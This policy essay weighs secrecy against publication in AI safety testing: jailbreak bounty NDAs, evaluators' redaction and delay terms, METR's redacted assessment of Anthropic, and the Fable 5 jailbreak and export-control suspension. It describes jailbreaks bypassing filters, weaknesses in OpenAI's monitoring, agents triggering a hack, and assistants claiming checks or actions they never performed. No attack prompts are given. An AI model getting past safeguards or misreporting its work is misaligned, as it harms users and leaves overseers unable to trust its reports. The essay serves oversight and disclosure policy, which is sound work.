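OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) states, "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." In July, OpenAI (2026) turned this bounty into an ongoing private programme, doubled the top reward to $50,000 and kept the NDA. The public terms mention no exception for governments or other developers. "Findings" could mean only what a participant sends to OpenAI, or also the discovery that the same prompt works on a competitor's model. The full contract may settle this, but a researcher deciding whether to apply can't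 tell from the public terms.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000. Participants may reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but without consent they may not disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones) outside of the Program". Read literally, this stops them from telling a government institute or another developer. It is unclear whether the ban covers the technique itself or only its use against Anthropic's model. A participant who later tests the same technique on a competitor's model, using an ordinary account, might reasonably regard that result as their own, but they would need to ask Anthropic or a lawyer to be sure.

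Some of this secrecy is sensible. Anthropic gives participants its test questions and free access to a version of the model for testing, and attackers would like both. The ban on discussing resolved jailbreaks is harder to justify. It may protect other companies' users, since a jailbreak Anthropic has blocked could still work on another company's model. But that risk is also a good reason to tell the other company, which participants can't do without Anthropic's consent.

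Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". She adds that they may not even be paid. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report similar complaints from users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who objected that OpenAI's participants must stay silent and have no recourse if the company rejects their submission. One said the subject interested them very much, but that an NDA was "a lot to ask". Forum comments are weak evidence of how many skilled researchers refuse to apply. Still, an NDA probably deters people who care about publishing the most, and some of them may post their jailbreaks publicly instead.

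Researchers who stay out of these bounties can still report a jailbreak to Anthropic by email or to OpenAI through its form. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that these researchers have nowhere safe to report weapons-related jailbreaks. That is an overstatement if they mean there is nowhere to send a report, but they are right that having somewhere to send one doesn't guarantee legal protection or a reply.

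Anthropic has shown that a jailbreak programme can work without an NDA. It opened one for cyberattack-related jailbreaks after the US government temporarily cut off access to its Fable 5 model. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a report, tell other affected developers and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, though Anthropic doesn't pay. They attribute the difference between the programmes to outside pressure. That may be part of the reason, but the programmes also cover different subjects. Anthropic notes in its account of Fable 5's safeguards that defenders use many of the same hacking techniques as attackers, which would be much harder to say of instructions for a biological weapon.

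### Two flaws in one product

Suppose a researcher tests an Anthropic assistant that works on customers' documents. A faulty sharing link lets one account open another account's files, which is a security flaw. The assistant also claims to have checked figures that it never checked, which is a behavioural flaw. The researcher observes this in 12 of 300 trials, or 4% (95% confidence interval about 2% to 7%). Both flaws are invented, but the table applies the rules of Anthropic's public security bounty as of May 2026.

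| | Faulty sharing link | Assistant that invents checks |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Only between the researcher's own accounts, and only as far as needed to prove the flaw | Outside the bounty, so the ordinary terms of use apply |
| Reporting | Through HackerOne, with a working demonstration | By email, with enough detail to replicate it |
| Payment | Yes, if nobody reported it first | No |
| Telling a government | Only after Anthropic's written confirmation | No restriction in the bounty rules |
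| Telling other developers | Free to report similar flaws in their products | No restriction in the bounty rules |
| Publishing | Only after Anthropic's written confirmation | No restriction in the bounty rules |
| Safe harbour | Yes, if Anthropic accepts that the researcher acted in good faith | None promised |

The researcher's legal protection covers only the finding they can't yet publish, not the one they can publish immediately. The gap hardly matters here, because asking an assistant to check figures is ordinary use. It would matter if the behavioural flaw were that the assistant writes racist abuse when asked, because the researcher would have to break the usage policy to measure it.

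The difficulty with the sharing link is timing. Anthropic says that it fully supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate when they do so, but it sets no deadline for giving its written confirmation. If a repair took five months, as EchoLeak's did, the researcher would have to keep quiet for that long or publish without confirmation and risk losing the safe harbour. OpenAI's bounty rules in November 2025 were slightly better, since the company aimed to authorise publication within 90 days of a report, but this was only a target and a researcher couldn't rely on it.

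If the same researcher found a universal jailbreak for biological questions, they could email it to Anthropic without signing anything. They could instead apply to the private bounty and, if accepted, compete for up to $35,000 in exchange for agreeing to stay silent, with no stated end date.

### When publication would help attackers

The main objection to unrestricted publication is that it gives attackers a working method. This objection has almost no force when the flaw is a model's false claim about checking figures, as with o3's fabrications. It is much stronger for a universal jailbreak that produces help with weapons, because users can't protect themselves against it and its victims may never have used the product.

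Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks related to cyberattacks reflects this concern. A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero for how easily attackers could find it, while one that is already public gets the full score. A researcher who posts a jailbreak can therefore make their own finding more severe. Anthropic also endorses the security community's long-held view that responsible public disclosure helps defenders more than attackers. But that view depends on many defenders being able to use the information. With a jailbreak, only the affected developers can do much, and a researcher can tell them privately.

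Advocates of publication mostly accept that it can be dangerous. Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that posting a powerful jailbreak before the developer has fixed it is unsafe. They want contracts that keep dangerous material confidential but let evaluators disclose the flaw itself.

One compromise is to report that a flaw exists without publishing the method. Users and governments learn that the safeguard failed, and the developer has to explain its response. But other researchers can't independently replicate the finding. If the developer disputes the flaw's severity, readers have to decide whom to believe, unless a trusted third party has seen the evidence.

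Even announcing a flaw without details may encourage attackers to look for it. Suppose again that attackers have a 2% chance of finding a flaw each month, or about 10% over a five-month repair, and that the announcement doubles the monthly chance to 4%. If publicity cuts the repair time to two months, the total chance falls to about 8%, but if it cuts the repair time only to three months, the chance rises to nearly 12%. The announcement therefore has to roughly halve the repair time to avoid helping attackers, leaving aside any benefit to users who take precautions. For jailbreaks, the announcement may reveal very little. One of the two authors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple public techniques, so attackers already have good reason to look.

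Another compromise is to publish everything after a fixed time, such as the 90 days in the safe harbour proposal. Users get no warning before then and, as with software bugs, attackers get the method if the developer misses the deadline. For a weapons-related jailbreak, the developer may also doubt the threat to publish, knowing that a responsible researcher won't release a method that still works. A researcher could more believably threaten to announce on day 90 that the flaw remains unfixed, without releasing the prompts.

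A third option is an NDA that expires when the developer fixes the flaw or after a set period, whichever comes first. The developer can then no longer hide an embarrassing result permanently, but the researcher can't warn anyone during the term, even if attacks begin, unless the contract has exceptions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose exceptions for telling governments and for telling other developers whose models have the same flaw. They would also let researchers describe their work in general terms once the NDA expires, while keeping full prompts and harmful outputs confidential. This confidentiality seems necessary, since instructions for a weapon remain dangerous long after the developer has blocked the jailbreak that produced them. However, developers may share less with testers if they expect some of it to become public, and testers who know less about a safeguard will probably find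 fewer of its flaws.

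## The case for letting developers delay and redact

Developers defend limits on publication as a condition of access. An evaluator inside the company can read source code and training data, study what the safety monitors flagged and question the engineers, while a researcher with an ordinary account sees only the model's output. OpenAI says this deeper access helps assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But it also exposes trade secrets, unfixed weaknesses and details that could help rivals or weapons makers. A developer that couldn't keep these out of a published report would probably show evaluators much less.

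### What inside access adds

In autumn 2026, METR assessed how quickly Anthropic's models were improving and how much AI was contributing to the research. Anthropic had estimated that its models were improving 1.7 times as fast as before. METR put the figure at 1.9, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. METR's 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers both estimates. But thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the unreleased models ruled out an explanation that fit the public models alone, which was that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its usual rate.

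Access made more difference after a hack at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models had set off the attack, and METR and Redwood Research went to OpenAI to investigate. They planned to stay two days but spent six, over three visits, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. OpenAI gave them a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they pointed out gaps in the data that nobody without access to the company could have noticed.

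### What developers want to protect

Developers take some precautions to stop evaluators from carrying secrets to a competitor. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR's team because the evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic also keeps the team's work from METR colleagues who collaborate with it on other projects. The Indian Express reports that developers and evaluators discussed having employees watch embedded teams, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

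These precautions don't protect a secret that appears in the published report, so developers also want the right to redact. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, notes in its report on third-party assessments that outsiders may be unable to replicate a test exactly if doing so would reveal a company's intellectual property.

Withholding details of an unfixed weakness, or information that could help someone make or use a weapon, protects the public, much as Aim Security's embargo on EchoLeak did, while withholding a training method mainly protects the developer's revenue. Keeping the method secret may still serve the public, because developers give evaluators access voluntarily, and one that loses a valuable secret may not invite any evaluators back. But the same passage can be both commercially valuable and important for judging risk. A person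 with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

Suppose a system has ten serious flaws. Outsiders with ordinary accounts find three and publish all of them, while evaluators with inside access find eight but can publish only some. The public learns about more flaws from the second arrangement if the evaluators can publish at least four. Even if they publish only two, the developer learns about all eight, and users benefit if it fixes them. But outsiders usually don't know how many findings the developer removed or how many flaws it fixed, so they can't judge whether the arrangement is a good one.

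### Reporting tiers for biological tests

The developers' case is strongest for tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* recommends sorting the information from such tests into three tiers, and sharing any of it more widely only when evaluators are highly confident that this won't spread dangerous knowledge or draw attention to a way of misusing AI.

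| Tier | Who sees it | What belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | The research question, general methods, main findings in outline and limitations |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, other developers and trusted researchers, among others | Full threat scenarios, detailed methods and detailed interpretation of results |
| Private | The developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | Specific model vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets |

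The Forum puts specific vulnerabilities in the private tier because an attacker could learn from them which model to use and how. Only a few parties, such as the developer, the company deploying the model, the evaluator and national security bodies, need that information to make a decision. An evaluator can still tell the trusted network that a model is exploitable, as long as they don't identify the model or the method.

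If a model gave dangerous advice about a virus, for example, the evaluator could publish that a virology test had found a high risk. It could tell other developers that some current model's safeguards had failed. It would give the prompts and answers only to the model's developer and perhaps a government.

The Forum counts "a propensity to output hazardous information" as a vulnerability, though under other definitions in this debate it could be a behavioural flaw. Who sees the details of biological tests therefore depends on how dangerous those details are, whether or not the flaw is a security flaw.

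The Forum allows wider release once the developer has patched the vulnerability, or after a preset time, such as 12 months. Twelve months is about four times the usual embargo for software. If attackers have a 2% chance of finding a flaw each month, they have about a 22% chance of finding it within 12 months, compared with 6% within three. A long wait may still be right for a flaw that users can't guard against, but the developer shouldn't assume the wait is safe.

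Evaluators would find some of this advice hard to apply. The Forum suggests naming a model that is already publicly available, so that outside security experts can help. It also says not to publish that a particular model has an exploitable vulnerability if doing so could significantly increase biological risk. An evaluator who finds such a vulnerability in a popular chatbot can't follow both recommendations.

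The tiers also give the public the least detail about the most dangerous models. Some experts the Forum consulted want more transparency when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check the claim. If the model has the ability, the Forum says researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little more than an overall risk level. Withholding dangerous instructions is sensible. But alarming results are also the ones that could hurt a developer most commercially, so someone independent should decide which details are too dangerous to publish.

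### The terms evaluators have accepted

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

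The table compares three arrangements. Details of the OpenAI pilot come from The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, Anthropic's terms from Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), and the Apollo Research terms from a quotation by thezvi. The source for OpenAI's right to request a delay is its own November announcement.

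| | METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | METR's six staff at Anthropic, October 2026 | Apollo Research at OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on redactions | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI may request them |
| Grounds | Sensitive information | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| May the evaluator disclose them? | Not independently | Yes, and METR may say whether it thinks they were justified | Yes, and Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |
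| Permitted delay | No limit reported | No limit reported | OpenAI may request one, with no limit reported |
| Veto | None reported, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary | None | None over findings, but limits on using what employees say |

METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to the pilot, which ended on 11 August. They found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed them, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the pilot ended. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, the evaluators said the pilot was never meant to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public.

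Withholding the details until OpenAI had repaired the system made sense, but barring the evaluators from disclosing that OpenAI had made redactions is harder to justify. Under that restriction, evaluators can't show whether they wrote a short summary or the company cut it. OpenAI told Reuters that its standard practice lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions, so the pilot seems to have been an exception.

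OpenAI had allowed more openness a year earlier. When a reader asked about redactions in METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, Sato replied for METR and listed redacted material, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of an "assurance checklist". He added that none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions. The list gave readers a rough idea of what was missing without revealing anything confidential.

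Anthropic's terms for METR are the most favourable to publication of the three, but newer evaluators need the company's approval to publish. Anthropic told Reuters that this requirement applies while those evaluators learn how its models operate and build a working relationship with the company. An evaluator's inexperience is a good reason for Anthropic to check the facts before publication, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic should also be able to block an accurate report.

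The rule that OpenAI must attest to anything Apollo learns only from OpenAI employees can let the company veto a whistleblower's account. But if OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can announce the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

The other three assessors have different terms. Transluce will not be able to share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to thezvi. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will publish some of its findings but is writing mainly for OpenAI's researchers. METR's first assessment covers a single large training run, a narrower scope than it had proposed.

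Accepting secrecy in exchange for access is a worse deal for the public if the access is narrow. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It also said assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance.

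Limits on access can also leave gaps in a report before anyone redacts it. OpenAI may restrict what Apollo sees for security or technical reasons, or to protect intellectual property, according to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*. Apollo will list the questions it couldn't assess, which should help readers notice these gaps.

### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

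METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026, a week after the work ended. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information in the report, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German repost of METR's text. That right covers more than the narrow categories in Anthropic's October terms, and Anthropic describes the assessment as separate from its embedded programme. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It included a table of important evidence showing what it could and couldn't discuss, and warned that readers would have to rely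 on its judgement far more than was ideal.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the danger METR is worried about.

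A reader can still be fairly confident that progress has accelerated. METR's entire confidence interval for the benchmark result is above 1, and outsiders can run their own tests on the models Anthropic has released. But METR cautions that the benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look faster by comparison.

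The cause is much harder to check. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast as before, that estimate implies it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI. METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but readers can't see enough of the data to repeat the analysis.

According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average. This is the most striking number left in the report, but METR considers the ratings very weak evidence because people put little effort into answering informal polls, and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

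Readers can conclude least about future progress. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the following 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data, and it isn't confident in the result. Anthropic redacted that analysis, according to thezvi. METR also says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. Another expert team might have interpreted it differently, but the redactions prevent other teams from examining it.

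The report can still inform decisions that depend on the overall rate of progress. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher whose colleagues carried out the assessment, concluded from it that Anthropic had probably crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. The report is much less useful for deciding which part of AI research to regulate, because that requires knowing what is causing the speed-up.

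The redacted report was better than no report. But McCandlish gives two reasons for the redactions, which would justify different periods of secrecy. A commercial secret loses value as rivals develop similar methods, so Anthropic could release it after a year or two. Information that could guide dangerous progress might have to stay private for longer. Since Anthropic hasn't said which reason applies to which passage, outsiders can't suggest a release date for any passage.

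### Do invited evaluators soften their findings?

Even a small risk of losing access can make an evaluator soften its criticism. Suppose a harsh sentence has a 10% chance of ending a relationship that would have produced five more reports. Publishing it would lose the evaluator half a report on average, and a careful evaluator might decide that the sentence isn't worth it. Rumman Chowdhury told Reuters that evaluators know "explicitly or implicitly" that they give something up for their privileged access.

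In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood said that they edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's feedback, and that OpenAI redacted non-public information. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

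METR and Redwood worried about losing future investigations by anyone, not only their own. So an evaluator with no selfish motive might still soften a report, for a reason many people would find respectable. Changes of tone and emphasis also matter more than they may seem to, because many readers remember a report's tone better than its details.

On the day it published the redacted assessment, METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had recently given six METR staff employee-level access. A thoroughly captured evaluator would not have published that criticism, but one blunt report doesn't show how many others were gentler than they should have been,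 since outsiders never see the first drafts.

METR may also be better placed than most evaluators to be blunt. It is funded by donations and says it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Few other evaluators have such funding. Faculty, for example, which will evaluate Anthropic's models, belongs to the consultancy Accenture. Donations can protect METR from the loss of a fee, but it still relies on developers for access and for the free use of models in its research.

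The people who talk to evaluators may soften their accounts too. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with the Hugging Face report, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside collaboration. All three consider the November terms a retreat from Altman's promise, according to thezvi, but they have an obvious grievance against the company. The dismissals could discourage other staff from talking to evaluators, thezvi thinks, and those who do talk may well say less, whether or not OpenAI was right to dismiss the three.

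### Safeguards against abuse of the redaction right

A public letter from evaluators calls for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed it. In October, METR proposed that developers also allow private interviews with staff, permit timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters.

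Disclosing redactions is the easiest of these to adopt, because it reveals none of the developer's secrets. The evaluator can go further and judge whether the redactions were reasonable. For its March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, METR (2026) read the unredacted original and assessed the scope of the redactions and whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them. Readers then know that someone outside the company has read the missing passages, but they still have to trust that reviewer's judgment.

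A second outside reader would reduce that dependence. The Forum's middle tier already allows evaluators to share sensitive biological results with governments and trusted researchers. A developer could do the same with other kinds of redacted evidence. For instance, Anthropic could let a government institute check METR's 80% estimate against the redacted data and publish only whether it agreed.

Limiting redaction to narrow grounds helps less than it seems to, because the effect depends on the subject of the report. Anthropic treats information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive. A rule that allowed developers to redact only this information would remove very little from a report on whether a model lies to users, but it could remove most of a report on why training is getting faster. OpenAI's promise not to redact a finding just because it is unfavourable has a similar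 weakness, because unfavourable findings will often rest on confidential evidence.

Fixed limits on delay are common in software security, but the reported terms of all three arrangements include none. A contract could give the developer 30 days to check a report and request redactions, with more time only for a weakness it is repairing. It could also put an expiry date on each commercial redaction and require the developer to give a new reason to extend it.

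Independent funding would at least remove the need to please a paying client. Anthropic says its evaluators should own no stake in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is hard to achieve while Anthropic decides which evaluators get access. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners also keep most of what they learn secret, but a bank can't send them away, and the regulator can order the bank to change its practices. METR has neither advantage, so publication is the main pressure it can apply. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI executives signed in September 2026, includes independent evaluation but doesn't specify how it should work, so evaluators still have to negotiate these terms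 with each company.

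## Is a jailbreak a security flaw or a behavioural one?

Some of the strictest secrecy terms in AI testing apply to jailbreaks, yet people disagree about what kind of flaw a jailbreak is. Like a typical security flaw, it involves an attacker who deliberately works around a safeguard, and other people can often repeat the attack. But the failure is in how the model or its filters behave, and a jailbreak need not breach anyone's system or data.

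No developer has a complete fix for jailbreaks. Anthropic conceded in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to them. UK AISI found that every system it tested could be bypassed in some way, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (2025). Google says it doesn't run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who quote that explanation, reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. Both could be right, because a developer can block one class quickly and still be unable to block the next.

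The table compares a universal jailbreak with two flaws from earlier sections.

| | EchoLeak | Universal jailbreak for weapons questions | o3's invented actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs an attacker | Yes | Yes | No |
| Breaches someone's system or data | Yes | No | No |
| One demonstration is enough | Yes | Usually | No, because the rate matters |
| Developer can repair it | Yes, this instance | Only technique by technique | Only partly, by retraining |
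| Details help attackers | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| Users can protect themselves | Hardly | No | Yes |

A dangerous jailbreak therefore has the features that justified keeping EchoLeak secret, but it has no clean fix like the one Aim Security used to decide when to publish.

### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for cyber defence. It released Fable 5 to the public with filters against dangerous hacking requests. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times without hearing an objection.

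Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past the filters. Fable 5 then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. Axios reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

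On Friday 12 June, the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. The Commerce Department's export-control order reached the company at 5:21 pm Washington time. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 pm it had switched off both models for everyone.

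### Did Amazon tell Anthropic first?

Amazon probably told Anthropic before it told the government, but the date isn't public. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic" and place this before Jassy's calls. Three days after the order, Kahn (2026) wrote in Fortune that it was still unclear when Amazon had first contacted Anthropic. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) of 12 June, Anthropic confirmed only that it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order.

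Even if Amazon told Anthropic on launch day, Anthropic had only about two days before Jassy spoke to officials, less than the seven days it gives other companies when attackers are already exploiting a flaw. Jassy didn't publish anything, so this was not a broken embargo in the usual sense. But the government's response took the product away from users faster than publication would have.

### What the government and Anthropic dispute

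David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the government's account the day after the order. He said a trusted partner had found a way through the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks said the administration had then acted "reluctantly", according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). According to Digital Today, the National Security Agency (NSA) had reviewed Amazon's findings, and officials judged the evidence sufficient.

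Anthropic called the finding a narrow jailbreak that exposed nothing unusual. It said that withdrawing models on this standard would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

The table shows the main disagreements. Its sources also include Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*, and Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

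| | Government side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| Seriousness | A threat to national security | Routine defensive work that weaker models can also do |
| Warning | Export controls came after officials had spent hours "begging" for cooperation | A 90-minute deadline, with no details of the threat |
| Anthropic's response | Amodei refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model | Amodei explained that the jailbreak was narrow |
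| Chinese use | Officials reportedly suspected that a China-linked group had used the jailbreak | The White House never raised Chinese access |
| Safeguards | CAISI and the NSA found Anthropic's first changes inadequate | CAISI agreed that the old and new safeguards were both extraordinarily strong |

Some of these accounts are compatible. Officials could have spent Friday morning asking Anthropic to pull the model and then set a 90-minute deadline at 1 pm. CAISI could also have thought the safeguards were strong and still wanted them stronger. The claim about Chinese use has the least support. It comes from unnamed sources, and Semafor, which published it, said it was unclear what evidence the government had.

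Anthropic has since published test results that bear on how serious the jailbreak was. Many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. This is good evidence that Amazon's researchers obtained nothing they couldn't have got from other models, but weaker evidence about what an attacker could have obtained with the same technique. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* says the flaws in Amazon's test were either already known or planted by the researchers. Such a test can't show whether the technique would also have led Fable 5 to flaws that no other model could find. An administration official told Axios that other models didn't pose the same threat because they fell short of Mythos's abilities, which suggests officials were worried about this possibility.

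Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security, wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse for defenders. Anthropic had given her Amazon's paper, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. By Moussouris's account, her colleagues hadn't read the paper, so their letter is useful evidence about what other models can do but provides little evidence about Amazon's finding.

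### The repair and its costs

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, and a US official told Axios that agency heads gradually approved the changes. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. A working software patch closes a particular hole every time, but this filter can still let some attempts through. If exactly 1% of attempts got through, independently of each other, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The real risk is probably lower, because repeated attempts are unlikely to be independent and may attract attention. Anthropic also says that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

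The filter also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no rate when it announced the change. If users sent ten million harmless coding requests a day, wrongly blocking an extra 0.5% would affect 50,000 of them. Anthropic passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, an older model, so users still get an answer, but it may be worse. Some users had already complained that Fable 5 was too restrictive when it first came out, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

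Moussouris argues in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that these side effects fall on people who repair software, most of whom will never qualify for Mythos 5. Attackers can switch to foreign or downloadable models. Before the repair, she predicted that any fix would weaken the model for defence, and Anthropic's description of the side effects partly supports her. That description doesn't settle whether the fix was worthwhile, because that depends on how much harm the old filter would have let through.

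### When to tell a government

Governments can sometimes force a repair that a finder can't. According to the US official, CAISI and the NSA got Anthropic to go beyond its first changes to Fable 5. That is a good reason to involve officials early if a jailbreak endangers people who have never used the product, particularly if the developer hasn't responded.

But a finder who tells a government loses control of what happens next. Herrera and Nolan say it is unclear whether Jassy expected export controls. Defenders, like everyone else, lost access to the model for nearly three weeks. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage developers from being open with the government about their models, which would make it harder for officials to learn of future flaws.

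Existing hostility can also affect how officials respond, or at least whether others trust their response. The administration had already fallen out with Anthropic over military uses of its models. Sacks denied that this was connected to the order, but Senator Mark Warner questioned whether the order was based on objective security concerns. Anthropic's choice of reviewer didn't improve relations. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration regarded the expert as a "radical Democrat".

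An evaluator could avoid some of this by sending the same written report, with the same reference number, to the developer and a technical body such as CAISI. In June, Anthropic had only "verbal evidence" from the government and had to guess which report officials were relying on. The evaluator should also include the results of the same test on weaker models, because much of the argument was about that comparison.

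Few evaluators could call the Treasury Secretary, as Jassy did, but their reports to Anthropic may now reach officials. Anthropic has promised to notify the government when it identifies significant jailbreaks, and to give officials new safeguards to test. An evaluator who wants only Anthropic to know about a jailbreak should therefore ask who else will see the report.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

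After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders score a jailbreak on four measures.

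| Measure | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond their existing tools? | Available tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack does it help with? | A single vulnerability | Many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
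| Discoverability | How easily can attackers obtain it? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

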